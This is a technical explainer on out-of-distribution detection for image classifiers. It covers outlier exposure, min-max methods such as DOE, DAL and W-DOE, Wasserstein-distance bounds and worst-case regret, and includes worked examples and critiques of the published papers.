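# Min-max training for even out-of-distribution detection across unseen outliers

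## Detecting outliers and training with example outliers

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier has learned. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will still name one of the ten when it receives a photograph of a house number or a patch of woven cloth. A detector should flag such a photograph so that the system can fall back on a cautious default or pass the case to a person. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) gives self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as examples where this is especially important.

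In-distribution data are inputs of the kind and classes that the classifier learned. An outlier, or out-of-distribution input, is one whose true class is not among them. One effective way to build a detector is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on example outliers as well as its ordinary data. However, the outliers that appear in use are mostly of other kinds, and a detector may catch nearly all of one kind while missing half of another. Min-max training tries to make detection more even by repeatedly searching for the outliers that the current detector handles worst and training on them. The main methods of this type are DOE and DAL, both from 2023, and W-DOE, from 2025.

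Several neighbouring fields work on much the same problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) separates them mainly by their data. Novelty detection treats all the training data as a single normal class, while anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples among the normal ones. Open-set recognition holds back some classes of a data set and tests on those. Out-of-distribution detection usually keeps all the classes and takes its test outliers from a different data set.

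### Why a classifier is confident about outliers

For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw outputs called logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Softmax probabilities always sum to one, and there is no output for "none of these". The exponential in softmax also magnifies small differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and logits of 5 and 0 give it 0.993. A network could still indicate doubt by spreading probability evenly over the classes, but ordinary training does little to encourage this on unfamiliar inputs, because every training image has one correct class and the loss falls as the probability of that class rises. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution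 Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, that a network's confidence can grow without any evidence for it. They studied networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays in one region, where the logits change in proportion to the factor. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit, so the largest probability approaches 1 along almost every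 direction.

The theorem assumes that inputs can move outwards without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so it does not directly cover images. For images, the evidence comes from experiments like the one with noise. The problem persists, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) still takes overconfidence on outliers as its starting point.

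### Scores and thresholds

A detector needs a score $s(x)$ that tends to be high for in-distribution data and low for outliers, and a threshold $\tau$. It accepts an input $x$ if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it as an outlier otherwise. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the threshold so that the detector accepts most in-distribution data, typically 95%.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

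$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

A classifier's confidence can help detect outliers even when it is misleadingly high on them, because the score only has to rank outliers below in-distribution inputs. If noise gets a confidence of 91% and real digits mostly get 99%, a threshold between the two separates the noise from most of the digits.

MSP runs into trouble when many classes look alike. ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has about a thousand classes, and some of them differ only in fine detail. A perfectly ordinary image may split its probability among several similar classes and end up with a low MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed MaxLogit, which takes the largest logit before the softmax:

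$$s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

Suppose there are three classes, two of them similar breeds of dog. A clear photograph of a dog gives logits of 10, 10 and 0, and an outlier gives 3, 0 and 0. The photograph's MSP is 0.50 and the outlier's is 0.91, so MSP wrongly ranks the outlier as more in-distribution. MaxLogit ranks them correctly, with scores of 10 and 3. DOE and W-DOE use MaxLogit by default, while DAL uses MSP, so differences between their published results may come partly from the choice of score.

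### Measuring detection

FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution data. Lower is better. Take twenty in-distribution images with these scores:

0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.41

and five outliers with these:

0.89, 0.72, 0.55, 0.38, 0.30

Accepting 95% of the first group means accepting nineteen of the twenty, which puts the threshold at 0.70. Two of the five outliers score above it, at 0.89 and 0.72, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

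AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, and the in-distribution image has the higher score in 90 of them, so AUROC is 90%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

The same change can affect the two measures very differently. If the image at 0.70 had scored 0.54 instead, the threshold would drop to 0.54, a third outlier would pass, and FPR95 would rise to 60%, while AUROC would fall only from 90% to 89%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few in-distribution images near the threshold.

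An AUROC below 50% means that outliers usually score higher than in-distribution examples. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a classifier on photographs of apple leaves, covering four diseases and a healthy class, and used MSP to detect outliers. The AUROC was 41.5% against photographs of flowers, and even against photographs of cars it was only 48.2%.

FPR95 has two meanings, which matters when reading older papers. The original outlier exposure paper treats outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution data wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the example above, the detector would have to catch all five outliers and would reject seven of the twenty ordinary images in doing so, giving an FPR95 of 35% instead of 40%. DOE, DAL and W-DOE all use the definition given above. AUROC is the same whichever class is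 treated as positive.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced the method as outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Earlier researchers had trained a second network to generate synthetic outliers close to the classifier's decision boundary. Hendrycks et al. found that a large, varied set of real images was enough. Training on images distorted with noise did not help the classifier detect other outliers, because it quickly memorised the noise pattern.

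For most of their image experiments, they took a trained classifier and trained it for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) with example outliers mixed in. They did not use the test outliers for training or for choosing settings. The training still helped with unfamiliar kinds of outliers. For example, a classifier of house numbers whose only example outliers were natural photographs could then detect emojis and letters from street signs.

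The example outliers available in training are called auxiliary outliers. Write $D_{\text{in}}$ for the distribution of in-distribution data, $D_{\text{aux}}$ for that of the auxiliary outliers, and $\theta$ for the network's weights. Outlier exposure then solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(x'))\big]$$

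The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every class probability $1/K$, with the network's prediction on an auxiliary outlier. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The original paper used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and with these values the network lost almost no accuracy on its own classes.

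Written out, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(x')) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x') \;-\; \log K$$

Since $\log K$ is a constant, training can drop it and minimise the first part alone, the average over classes of minus the log-probability:

$$\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

With two classes and natural logarithms, a confident prediction of 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of $-\tfrac{1}{2}(\log 0.99 + \log 0.01) \approx 2.31$. A prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.71, and an even split has the minimum loss, 0.69. The corresponding divergences are 1.61, 0.02 and 0. The loss grows without bound as the probability of any class approaches zero.

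The DOE paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), omits the logarithm from its formula for this loss. As printed, the formula is minus the sum of the probabilities divided by $K$, which equals $-1/K$ for every prediction, so the network could learn nothing from it. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the same sentence describes the loss as a divergence to the uniform distribution. *W-DOE* (Wang, Han and colleagues) gives the divergence correctly, and Shah writes out the version with the logarithm.

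Wan and colleagues object that training towards an even split throws away useful information. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, and a network that learns to rate the two labels equally likely loses that relation. They instead train towards a softened copy of the network's own prediction. They support this partly with an upper bound on the average gap between in-distribution and outlier scores. Such a bound limits the gap but doesn't show how large training will make it, so their case depends more on their experiments. DOE, DAL and W-DOE all keep the even split.

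A varied set of auxiliary outliers is also not always available. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but faults are rare and recordings of many different faults are hard to collect.

### The min-max form

Outlier exposure lowers the average loss over the auxiliary outliers. Min-max training replaces that average with a worst case. In a form close to the one that Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the DAL paper, give, the objective is

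$$\min_\theta \; \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x')\big] \Big]$$

The ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of outlier distributions that includes the auxiliary one. The inner search holds the network fixed and looks in $\mathcal{Q}$ for the distribution with the highest outlier loss, meaning the outliers on which the network is most wrongly confident. The outer update holds those outliers fixed and changes the weights so that the network has a lower loss on them and still labels in-distribution data correctly. A different distribution may then be the worst, so the search repeats. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the auxiliary distribution, the formula reduces to outlier exposure.

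Distributionally robust optimization minimises the largest expected loss over a stated set of distributions. DOE and W-DOE change one part of the formula by searching for the largest regret instead of the largest loss. Regret is the loss on a distribution minus the lowest loss that any network of the same kind could reach on it.

Hein and colleagues published an early related method in the same month as outlier exposure. They first trained networks to make low-confidence predictions on noise images, but found that the networks were still confident on other images close to the noise. They then added an inner search, which took 40 small steps from each noise image to look for the image with the most confident prediction, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained the network on the result. This search is approximate and may miss the true worst case.

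### The image sets

Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from a small number of public image collections.

| Image set | Contents | Role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | In-distribution |
| CIFAR-100 | Same size and number of images, 100 classes | In-distribution; also test outliers for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet | Photographs in about 1,000 classes | In-distribution |
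| Tiny-ImageNet | Small images from 200 ImageNet classes | Auxiliary outliers for CIFAR |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 32 × 32 images collected from the web | Auxiliary outliers for CIFAR |
| ImageNet-21K-P | Cleaned and resized version of a much larger ImageNet | Auxiliary outliers for ImageNet |
| SVHN | House numbers | Test outliers for CIFAR |
| LSUN, iSUN | Scenes | Test outliers for CIFAR |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | Test outliers for CIFAR and ImageNet |
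| Places365 | Scenes of 365 kinds | Test outliers for CIFAR and ImageNet |
| iNaturalist, SUN | Plants and animals; scenes | Test outliers for ImageNet |

In their CIFAR experiments, DOE and W-DOE train with Tiny-ImageNet as the outlierData, while DAL and the original outlier exposure work use 80 Million Tiny Images. Results from papers that train with different outliers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the in-distribution data and the test outliers match.

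Researchers remove outlier images whose class also appears in the in-distribution data, but the remaining outliers can still closely resemble that data. For example, CIFAR-100 has a separate class for pickup trucks, which count as outliers when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution set, even though CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks. The average result over the five usual test sets for CIFAR depends more on scenes than on house numbers or textures, because three of the five (LSUN, iSUN and Places365) consist of scenes.

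## The gap between training outliers and unseen ones

The outliers used to train a detector come from a different distribution than the outliers it is used on. Judging how much this matters requires a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, and DAL and W-DOE both use the Wasserstein distance.

### The Wasserstein distance

Think of a distribution as a heap of sand, with more sand where inputs are more likely. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

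$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim \pi}\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\pi$ is a transport plan, which specifies how much probability moves from each point $x$ to each point $x'$. The set $\Pi(P,Q)$ contains every plan that turns $P$ into $Q$, and the infimum is the smallest value of the objective over these plans.

Suppose $P$ puts half its probability at 1 and half at 4, while $Q$ puts half at 2 and half at 8. Moving the half at 1 to 2 and the half at 4 to 8 covers distances of 1 and 4, an average of 2.5. Moving the half at 1 to 8 and the half at 4 to 2 covers 7 and 2, an average of 4.5. Plans that split the halves have averages in between, so the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average, 2.5.

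For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the distance is the difference between their means. Shifting every point by that difference turns one distribution into the other, and no plan can move the points less on average, because their mean has to change by that much.

Because the distance is an average, it can be small even when a small group of outliers is far away. The distance is 1 whether all the probability moves by 1 or a tenth of it moves by 10 and the rest stays in place.

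For images, the result also depends on how the distance between two images is measured. The W-DOE paper defines it as straight-line distance between inputs, while the DAL paper allows other measures. Pixel distances can be misleading because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels may change most of its pixel values without changing what it shows. In practice, both methods measure distance between features inside the network, which is not quite the same distance as in a theory stated for raw inputs.

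### A bound for ordinary outlier exposure

Write $R_{\text{in}}(\theta)$ for the expected cross-entropy loss on in-distribution data, and $R_{\text{aux}}(\theta)$ and $R_{\text{real}}(\theta)$ for the expected outlier loss on auxiliary outliers and on the real ones met in use. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that outlier exposure finds. Wang and colleagues give the following bound in the DAL paper, and the W-DOE paper has nearly the same one. With high probability,

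$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat\theta) + \lambda R_{\text{real}}(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta \big[R_{\text{in}}(\theta) + \lambda R_{\text{aux}}(\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda L\, W(D_{\text{real}}, D_{\text{aux}}) \;+\; \text{sampling error}$$

The first term on the right is the best training risk, the lowest value any weights could reach with unlimited data. In the second term, $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, the most the outlier loss can change per unit of distance between inputs.

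The main step of the proof is short. If an auxiliary outlier $x$ and a real outlier $x'$ are a distance $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ apart, the loss on $x'$ exceeds the loss on $x$ by at most $L\lVert x - x' \rVert$. Pairing up all the outliers by the cheapest transport plan and averaging gives

$$R_{\text{real}}(\theta) \le R_{\text{aux}}(\theta) + L\, W(D_{\text{real}}, D_{\text{aux}})$$

for any weights, including $\hat\theta$. The sampling error then covers the difference between training on a finite set of images and training on the whole distribution.

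In the W-DOE version, the sampling error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\min(m,n)}$, where $n$ is the number of in-distribution images and $m$ is the number of auxiliary outliers. Quadrupling both would halve the error. The distance term depends on neither number, so collecting more outliers of the same kinds does not reduce it, but collecting more varied ones might. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) has a theorem in which a more diverse auxiliary set lowers an upper bound on the detector's error, but notes that such sets are expensive to collect.

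### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes that the training images are independent draws from their distributions and that $\hat\theta$ is the set of weights with the lowest possible training loss. Gradient descent on a deep network may not find those weights.

The losses must also have an upper limit, which the outlier loss lacks on its own. Both papers therefore assume that inputs and weights are bounded. Image inputs are bounded. To justify the bound on weights, the papers cite regularization, which usually penalises large weights but need not set a strict limit on them.

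The distance term requires the loss to change gradually as the input changes. In a remark defending its assumptions, the W-DOE paper argues instead that the loss changes gradually with the weights. The DAL paper is clearer because it lists the two conditions separately. A ReLU network with bounded weights does satisfy the condition on inputs, but Hein and colleagues found confident predictions close to their noise images, which suggests that $L$ may be enormous. If $L$ is large enough, the right-hand side exceeds any loss the network could have, so the bound holds but doesn't constrain the loss.

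The sampling error can be large too. In the DAL paper's detailed version, one part of this error grows with the square root of the ratio of weights to in-distribution images. The network in the CIFAR experiments has about 2.2 million weights and trains on 50,000 images, so the square root is about 6.6 before multiplying by the other factors.

Even a tight bound would limit only the average outlier loss. It doesn't directly cover FPR95 and AUROC, which depend on how outliers score relative to in-distribution data.

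Wang and colleagues conclude in the W-DOE paper that detection on unseen data gets worse linearly as the Wasserstein distance grows. This does not follow, because an upper bound that rises with distance allows poor detection at a large distance but does not prove it. The DAL paper is more careful and says that a larger distance generally means a worse guarantee.

### A simulation in one dimension

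The W-DOE paper illustrates the problem using a single feature that follows a normal distribution in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is −2.5 for in-distribution data, 0.5 for real outliers, and 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 for auxiliary outliers. The paper samples only from the central 99.7% of each distribution, within three standard deviations of the mean, so that a boundary can separate the groups. It counts errors with the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

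The detector flags everything to the right of a boundary as an outlier. The boundary is halfway between the in-distribution mean and the auxiliary mean, which is the best position for two equally common normal distributions of the same width. With auxiliary outliers at 1.5, the boundary is at (−2.5 + 1.5)/2 = −0.5. That is two standard deviations below the mean of the real outliers, so the detector misses about 2% of them, the share of a normal distribution that lies below that point.

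| Auxiliary mean | Distance to real outliers | Boundary | Real outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 16% |
| 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 50% |

The share missed is $\Phi(W - 3)$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and would reach 84% at a distance of 4. The upper bound is a straight line above the simulated errors, but the errors themselves follow a curve. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply here, because the 0-1 loss jumps at the boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant.

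Swapping the positions of the two kinds of outlier shows why the bound can't be read as a prediction. If the auxiliary outliers are at 0.5 and the real ones at 3.5, the Wasserstein distance is still 3, but the boundary is now at −1, nine standard deviations below the mean of the real outliers. The share of real outliers the detector misses falls from 50% to almost zero. In this example, distance hurts detection only when the real outliers lie between the auxiliary ones and the in-distribution data.

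The training data also allow many different boundaries. When the auxiliary mean is 3.5, the in-distribution data end at −1 and the sampled auxiliary outliers start at 2, so any boundary between −1 and 2 makes no training errors. A boundary at −1 would catch almost all the real outliers and one at 2 would miss almost all of them, but ordinary training errors give no reason to prefer either.

### Adding a worst-case radius

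Min-max training gives a reason to move the boundary towards the in-distribution data. In the second part of the simulation, the auxiliary mean stays at 3.5, and the inner search may use any outlier distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the auxiliary one. Wang and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and move the boundary left by $\rho$ each time.

Another way to calculate the boundary is to assume that the worst case shifts the whole auxiliary distribution left by $\rho$, then take the midpoint of the two means again. Only one mean moves by $\rho$, so the boundary moves by only $\rho/2$.

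| Radius $\rho$ | Boundary, full shift | Missed | Boundary, new midpoint | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 27% | 0.35 | 38% |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 12% | 0.2 | 27% |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | 4% | 0.05 | 18% |

The benefit at a radius of 0.9 is much smaller under the midpoint rule that the paper uses for ordinary outlier exposure. The full shift keeps the boundary 3 units from the shifted auxiliary mean but only 2.1 from the in-distribution mean. Placing the boundary at the new midpoint makes both distances 2.55.

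The full shift also moves the boundary too far at larger radii. At a radius of 3, just enough to reach the real outliers, it puts the boundary at −2.5 and rejects half of the in-distribution data. The midpoint rule puts the boundary at −1, where training on the real outliers would have put it.

Neither calculation solves the min-max problem exactly, because the search doesn't have to shift all the outliers together. With the boundary at 0.5 and a radius of 0.9, it could move the nearest 36% of auxiliary outliers just across the boundary and leave the rest where they are. Moving the boundary left means outliers must move farther to cross it, and causes no errors on the sampled in-distribution data until the boundary reaches −1. The exact solution therefore lies at the edge of the in-distribution data, or slightly inside it, for any radius above zero. The simulation fairly illustrates the direction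 in which robust training pushes the boundary, but how far the boundary moves depends on the rule chosen. Both papers also prove a bound for robust training that counts only the distance beyond the radius.

### Which outliers help in practice

Results on real images are mixed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Their auxiliary outliers were TIN-597, a set of small ImageNet images. They trained for 100 epochs with an outlier weight of 0.5 and averaged results over three random seeds. They tested on six sets of images from unfamiliar classes: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365.

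Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six datasets but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it somewhat reduced accuracy on the known classes. The paper suggests that MNIST is too different from natural photographs for the training to carry over. This is plausible, but the paper did not test it by varying the auxiliary set. The method can also work on unusual kinds of images, as it did on emojis in the original outlier exposure experiments.

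*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) measures similarity more directly by comparing how strongly different images activate the last layers of a network. On small-scale data, an auxiliary set of 300,000 images closely resembled the test outliers by this measure, and outlier exposure helped greatly. On large-scale data, the auxiliary images from YFCC15M and Places were less similar to the test outliers. The paper describes careful selection of auxiliary data as crucial.

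When training outliers resemble test outliers, results are harder to interpret because the detector may have learned the peculiarities of a test collection. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) guards against this in its benchmark by dividing outliers into those near the in-distribution data and those far from it, then training on one group and testing on the other. Image benchmarks are often less strict. For example, Tiny ImageNet, one of the six test sets in the study by Li and colleagues, comes from the same parent collection as their auxiliary outliers.

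Shah's plant-disease study keeps the auxiliary outliers fixed and changes how training uses them. Shah fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on 8,527 photographs of apple leaves. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel. The test outliers were 8,041 photographs of cars, 5,640 of textures and 8,189 of flowers.

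| Training | AUROC: cars | Textures | Flowers | FPR95: cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| Extra outlier class | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Shah doesn't specify which definition of FPR95 the paper uses. Outliers get higher scores, which suggests the older definition, with outliers as the positive class. The first AUROC for flowers is 41.5% in the paper's table but 58% in its text.

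Outlier exposure helped with all three kinds of outlier, but unevenly. FPR95 fell by about 67 percentage points for textures and only 15 for flowers. Energy fine-tuning did much better on flowers with the same auxiliary images, so the poor result came at least partly from outlier exposure's loss and score. Energy fine-tuning scores an input by combining all its logits without turning them into probabilities, and trains the network to keep the scores of leaves and outliers apart. Shah tried a few settings for each method and reported the best, so small differences in the table may not mean much, but the difference between the two methods on flowers is large.

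Adding a sixth output to the network, trained to recognise outliers as a class of their own, did better still. Li and colleagues had much less success with the same idea. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its only example outliers. It could detect bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Cups and skyscrapers are a far less varied sample of outliers than ImageNet-O, which may explain much of the difference. Shah's network also had the advantage of earlier training on ImageNet.

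## What it means to detect all outliers equally well

Outlier exposure can help much more with some kinds of outlier than with others. In the DOE paper, Wang and colleagues therefore aim for detectors that perform "uniformly well" on unseen outliers. That phrase could mean at least four things: low average error, low worst-case error, equal error across kinds of outlier, or low worst-case regret.

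### Four ways to compare two detectors

The table below shows invented shares of outliers missed by two detectors that both accept 95% of in-distribution data. The last row gives, for each kind of outlier, the lowest share that any network of the same design could miss if it had to handle only that kind.

| | House numbers | Textures | Scenes | Average | Worst | Gap | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
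| Detector A | 2% | 28% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 28 points | 18 points |
| Detector B | 10% | 12% | 32% | 18% | 32% | 22 points | 9 points |
| Lowest possible | 1% | 10% | 28% | | | | |

The gap is the difference between a detector's highest and lowest error across kinds of outlier. Regret is a detector's error on one kind minus the lowest possible error on that kind. Detector A's worst regret is on textures (28 − 10 = 18), and Detector B's is on house numbers (10 − 1 = 9).

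Detector A has the lower worst-case error, and Detector B is better on the other three measures. A low worst-case error limits how large the errors can be, but they can still vary by any amount below that limit. For example, Detector A's miss rate is 15 times as high for scenes as for house numbers.

The average depends on the mix of test sets. If the benchmark had six sets of scenes instead of one, Detector A would have the lower average, 26.25% against 26.75%, and the other three measures would not change. Regret depends on the values in the last row, which are hard to know. If some network could miss only 5% of scenes, the worst regret would be 25 points for Detector A and 27 for Detector B, which would reverse their order.

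Equal error rates are not much use on their own, because a detector that misses half the outliers of every kind also has them. Minimising the worst-case error can even lead to such a result. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) gives an example with two predictors and four distributions, where the lowest possible worst-case error is 1/2. A predictor that is wrong half the time on all four achieves this, so training may select it even if the other predictor does better on some of them.

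The DOE paper measures uniform performance by the worst regret. This follows the mathematical use of "uniform", where one limit applies to every case but the values under it can differ. Training for a low worst regret therefore does not directly reward equal errors, so whether it makes them more even has to be tested.

### The worst case over all possible outliers

The worst case also depends on which outlier distributions are in the ambiguity set. If the set includes all of them, the worst one contains only the outliers with the highest loss. This is because, for a fixed network, the expected loss on a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of the losses on each. For example, Detector A misses 28% of textures and 30% of scenes, so it misses 29% of an even mix. The miss rate rises with the share of scenes and reaches 30% when there are only scenes.

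The same reasoning applies within the scenes. Putting more probability on the scenes with the highest loss raises the average, until all the probability is on a single image. Over all distributions $Q$ on a set of possible outliers $\mathcal{X}_{\text{out}}$,

$$\sup_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x)\big] = \sup_{x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{out}}} \ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x)$$

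The inner search thus reduces to finding the input with the highest loss or, if no input reaches the least upper bound on the loss, inputs that come arbitrarily close to it.

The worst case is still a single input when regret replaces loss. The lowest loss on a mixture is at least the average of the lowest losses on its parts, because one network has to handle all the parts. The regret on a mixture is therefore at most the average of the regrets on its parts.

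Some of these inputs may be very close to in-distribution data. If a ten-class network gives an image's correct class a probability of 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine classes, the outlier loss at that image is 6.12, compared with a minimum of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. The networks are continuous, so the loss is also close to 6.12 for any outlier very close to the image.

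A clear photograph of a cat may have no outliers that close, since it still shows a cat after a small change to one pixel. But if someone gradually turns it into a photograph of a house number, it must stop counting as a cat at some point, and outliers just past that point are arbitrarily close to images that still count as cats. If the outlier loss can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it can fall from 6.12 to its minimum of 2.30 only over a distance of at least $(6.12 - 2.30)/L = 3.82/L$, so a network that stays confident on cats right up to the boundary will also be confident on outliers just beyond it.

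The ambiguity set therefore has to be smaller. It might exclude outliers too close to in-distribution data, or limit how far the search can move from the auxiliary outliers.

Theoretical work on whether detection can be learned also relies on restrictions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) studies whether one algorithm can learn to detect outliers from many distributions rather than a single specified one. It proves that the answer depends on the distributions, so no guarantee covers every case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that error-free detection is impossible in general when the supports of in-distribution data and outliers (the regions of inputs to which each distribution gives any probability) overlap.

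The same paper gives a learning algorithm for cases where the two supports are separate and the in-distribution support is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Photographs are unlikely to form a convex set, because averaging two photographs of cats gives a double exposure, which may not look like an ordinary photograph.

A related restriction applies to classifiers that must keep labelling familiar classes correctly as the data change. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) say in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that researchers must make assumptions about both the type and the degree of change, because no model can cope with test data completely unlike its training data.

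### An example with a restricted set

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple case in which the restriction makes good worst-case performance possible. In-distribution data form a very tight cluster around the origin, and outliers form another tight cluster centred at a distance $\alpha$ from the origin in an unknown direction. Half the test inputs are outliers. The ambiguity set contains one such outlier distribution for each direction.

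If all the training outliers come from one cluster, the boundary that best separates them from in-distribution data is a flat surface halfway between the two clusters. Test outliers in the opposite direction fall on the in-distribution side, so the detector misses all of them. Its total error is 50%, because it still correctly accepts the in-distribution half of the test data.

Training on outliers spread in every direction at distance $\alpha$ instead produces a spherical boundary of radius $\alpha/2$. Every outlier cluster in the ambiguity set lies outside this boundary, so the worst-case error falls to zero.

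Mirzaei and colleagues use this to argue for diverse training outliers. The 50% figure comes from the flat boundary learned from one cluster, so a detector that already used a spherical boundary would avoid it. The zero figure also holds only for outliers at distance $\alpha$. A cluster at $0.4\alpha$ would lie inside the sphere, and the detector would miss all of it.

### Worst OOD regret

Wang and colleagues define the worst OOD regret of a network in the DOE paper. In the notation used for the min-max objective, it is

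$$\mathrm{WOR}(\theta) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x)\big] \;-\; \inf_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta'; x)\big] \Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the regret on $Q$, and the best weights $\theta'$ can differ between distributions. Worst-case risk keeps only the first term in the brackets.

In the DOE definition, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains all outlier distributions, but training searches only those it can produce by changing the network's weights. W-DOE's definition includes only distributions within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the auxiliary outlier distribution.

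The DOE paper uses regret rather than risk because regret accounts for how well the model can fit a very large space of unseen data. Wang and colleagues explain more fully in the W-DOE paper that some outliers have a high loss that the network cannot reduce much. A search based on risk would keep returning to these outliers, while one based on regret would favour outliers on which the network can still improve.

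Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, made a similar argument for a more general problem. They compared distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the worst-case risk, with minimax regret optimization, which minimises the worst-case regret. They were concerned that if the outcomes in one distribution are very noisy, every predictor has a high loss there, and that distribution can dominate the worst-case risk even when there is little left to learn from it.

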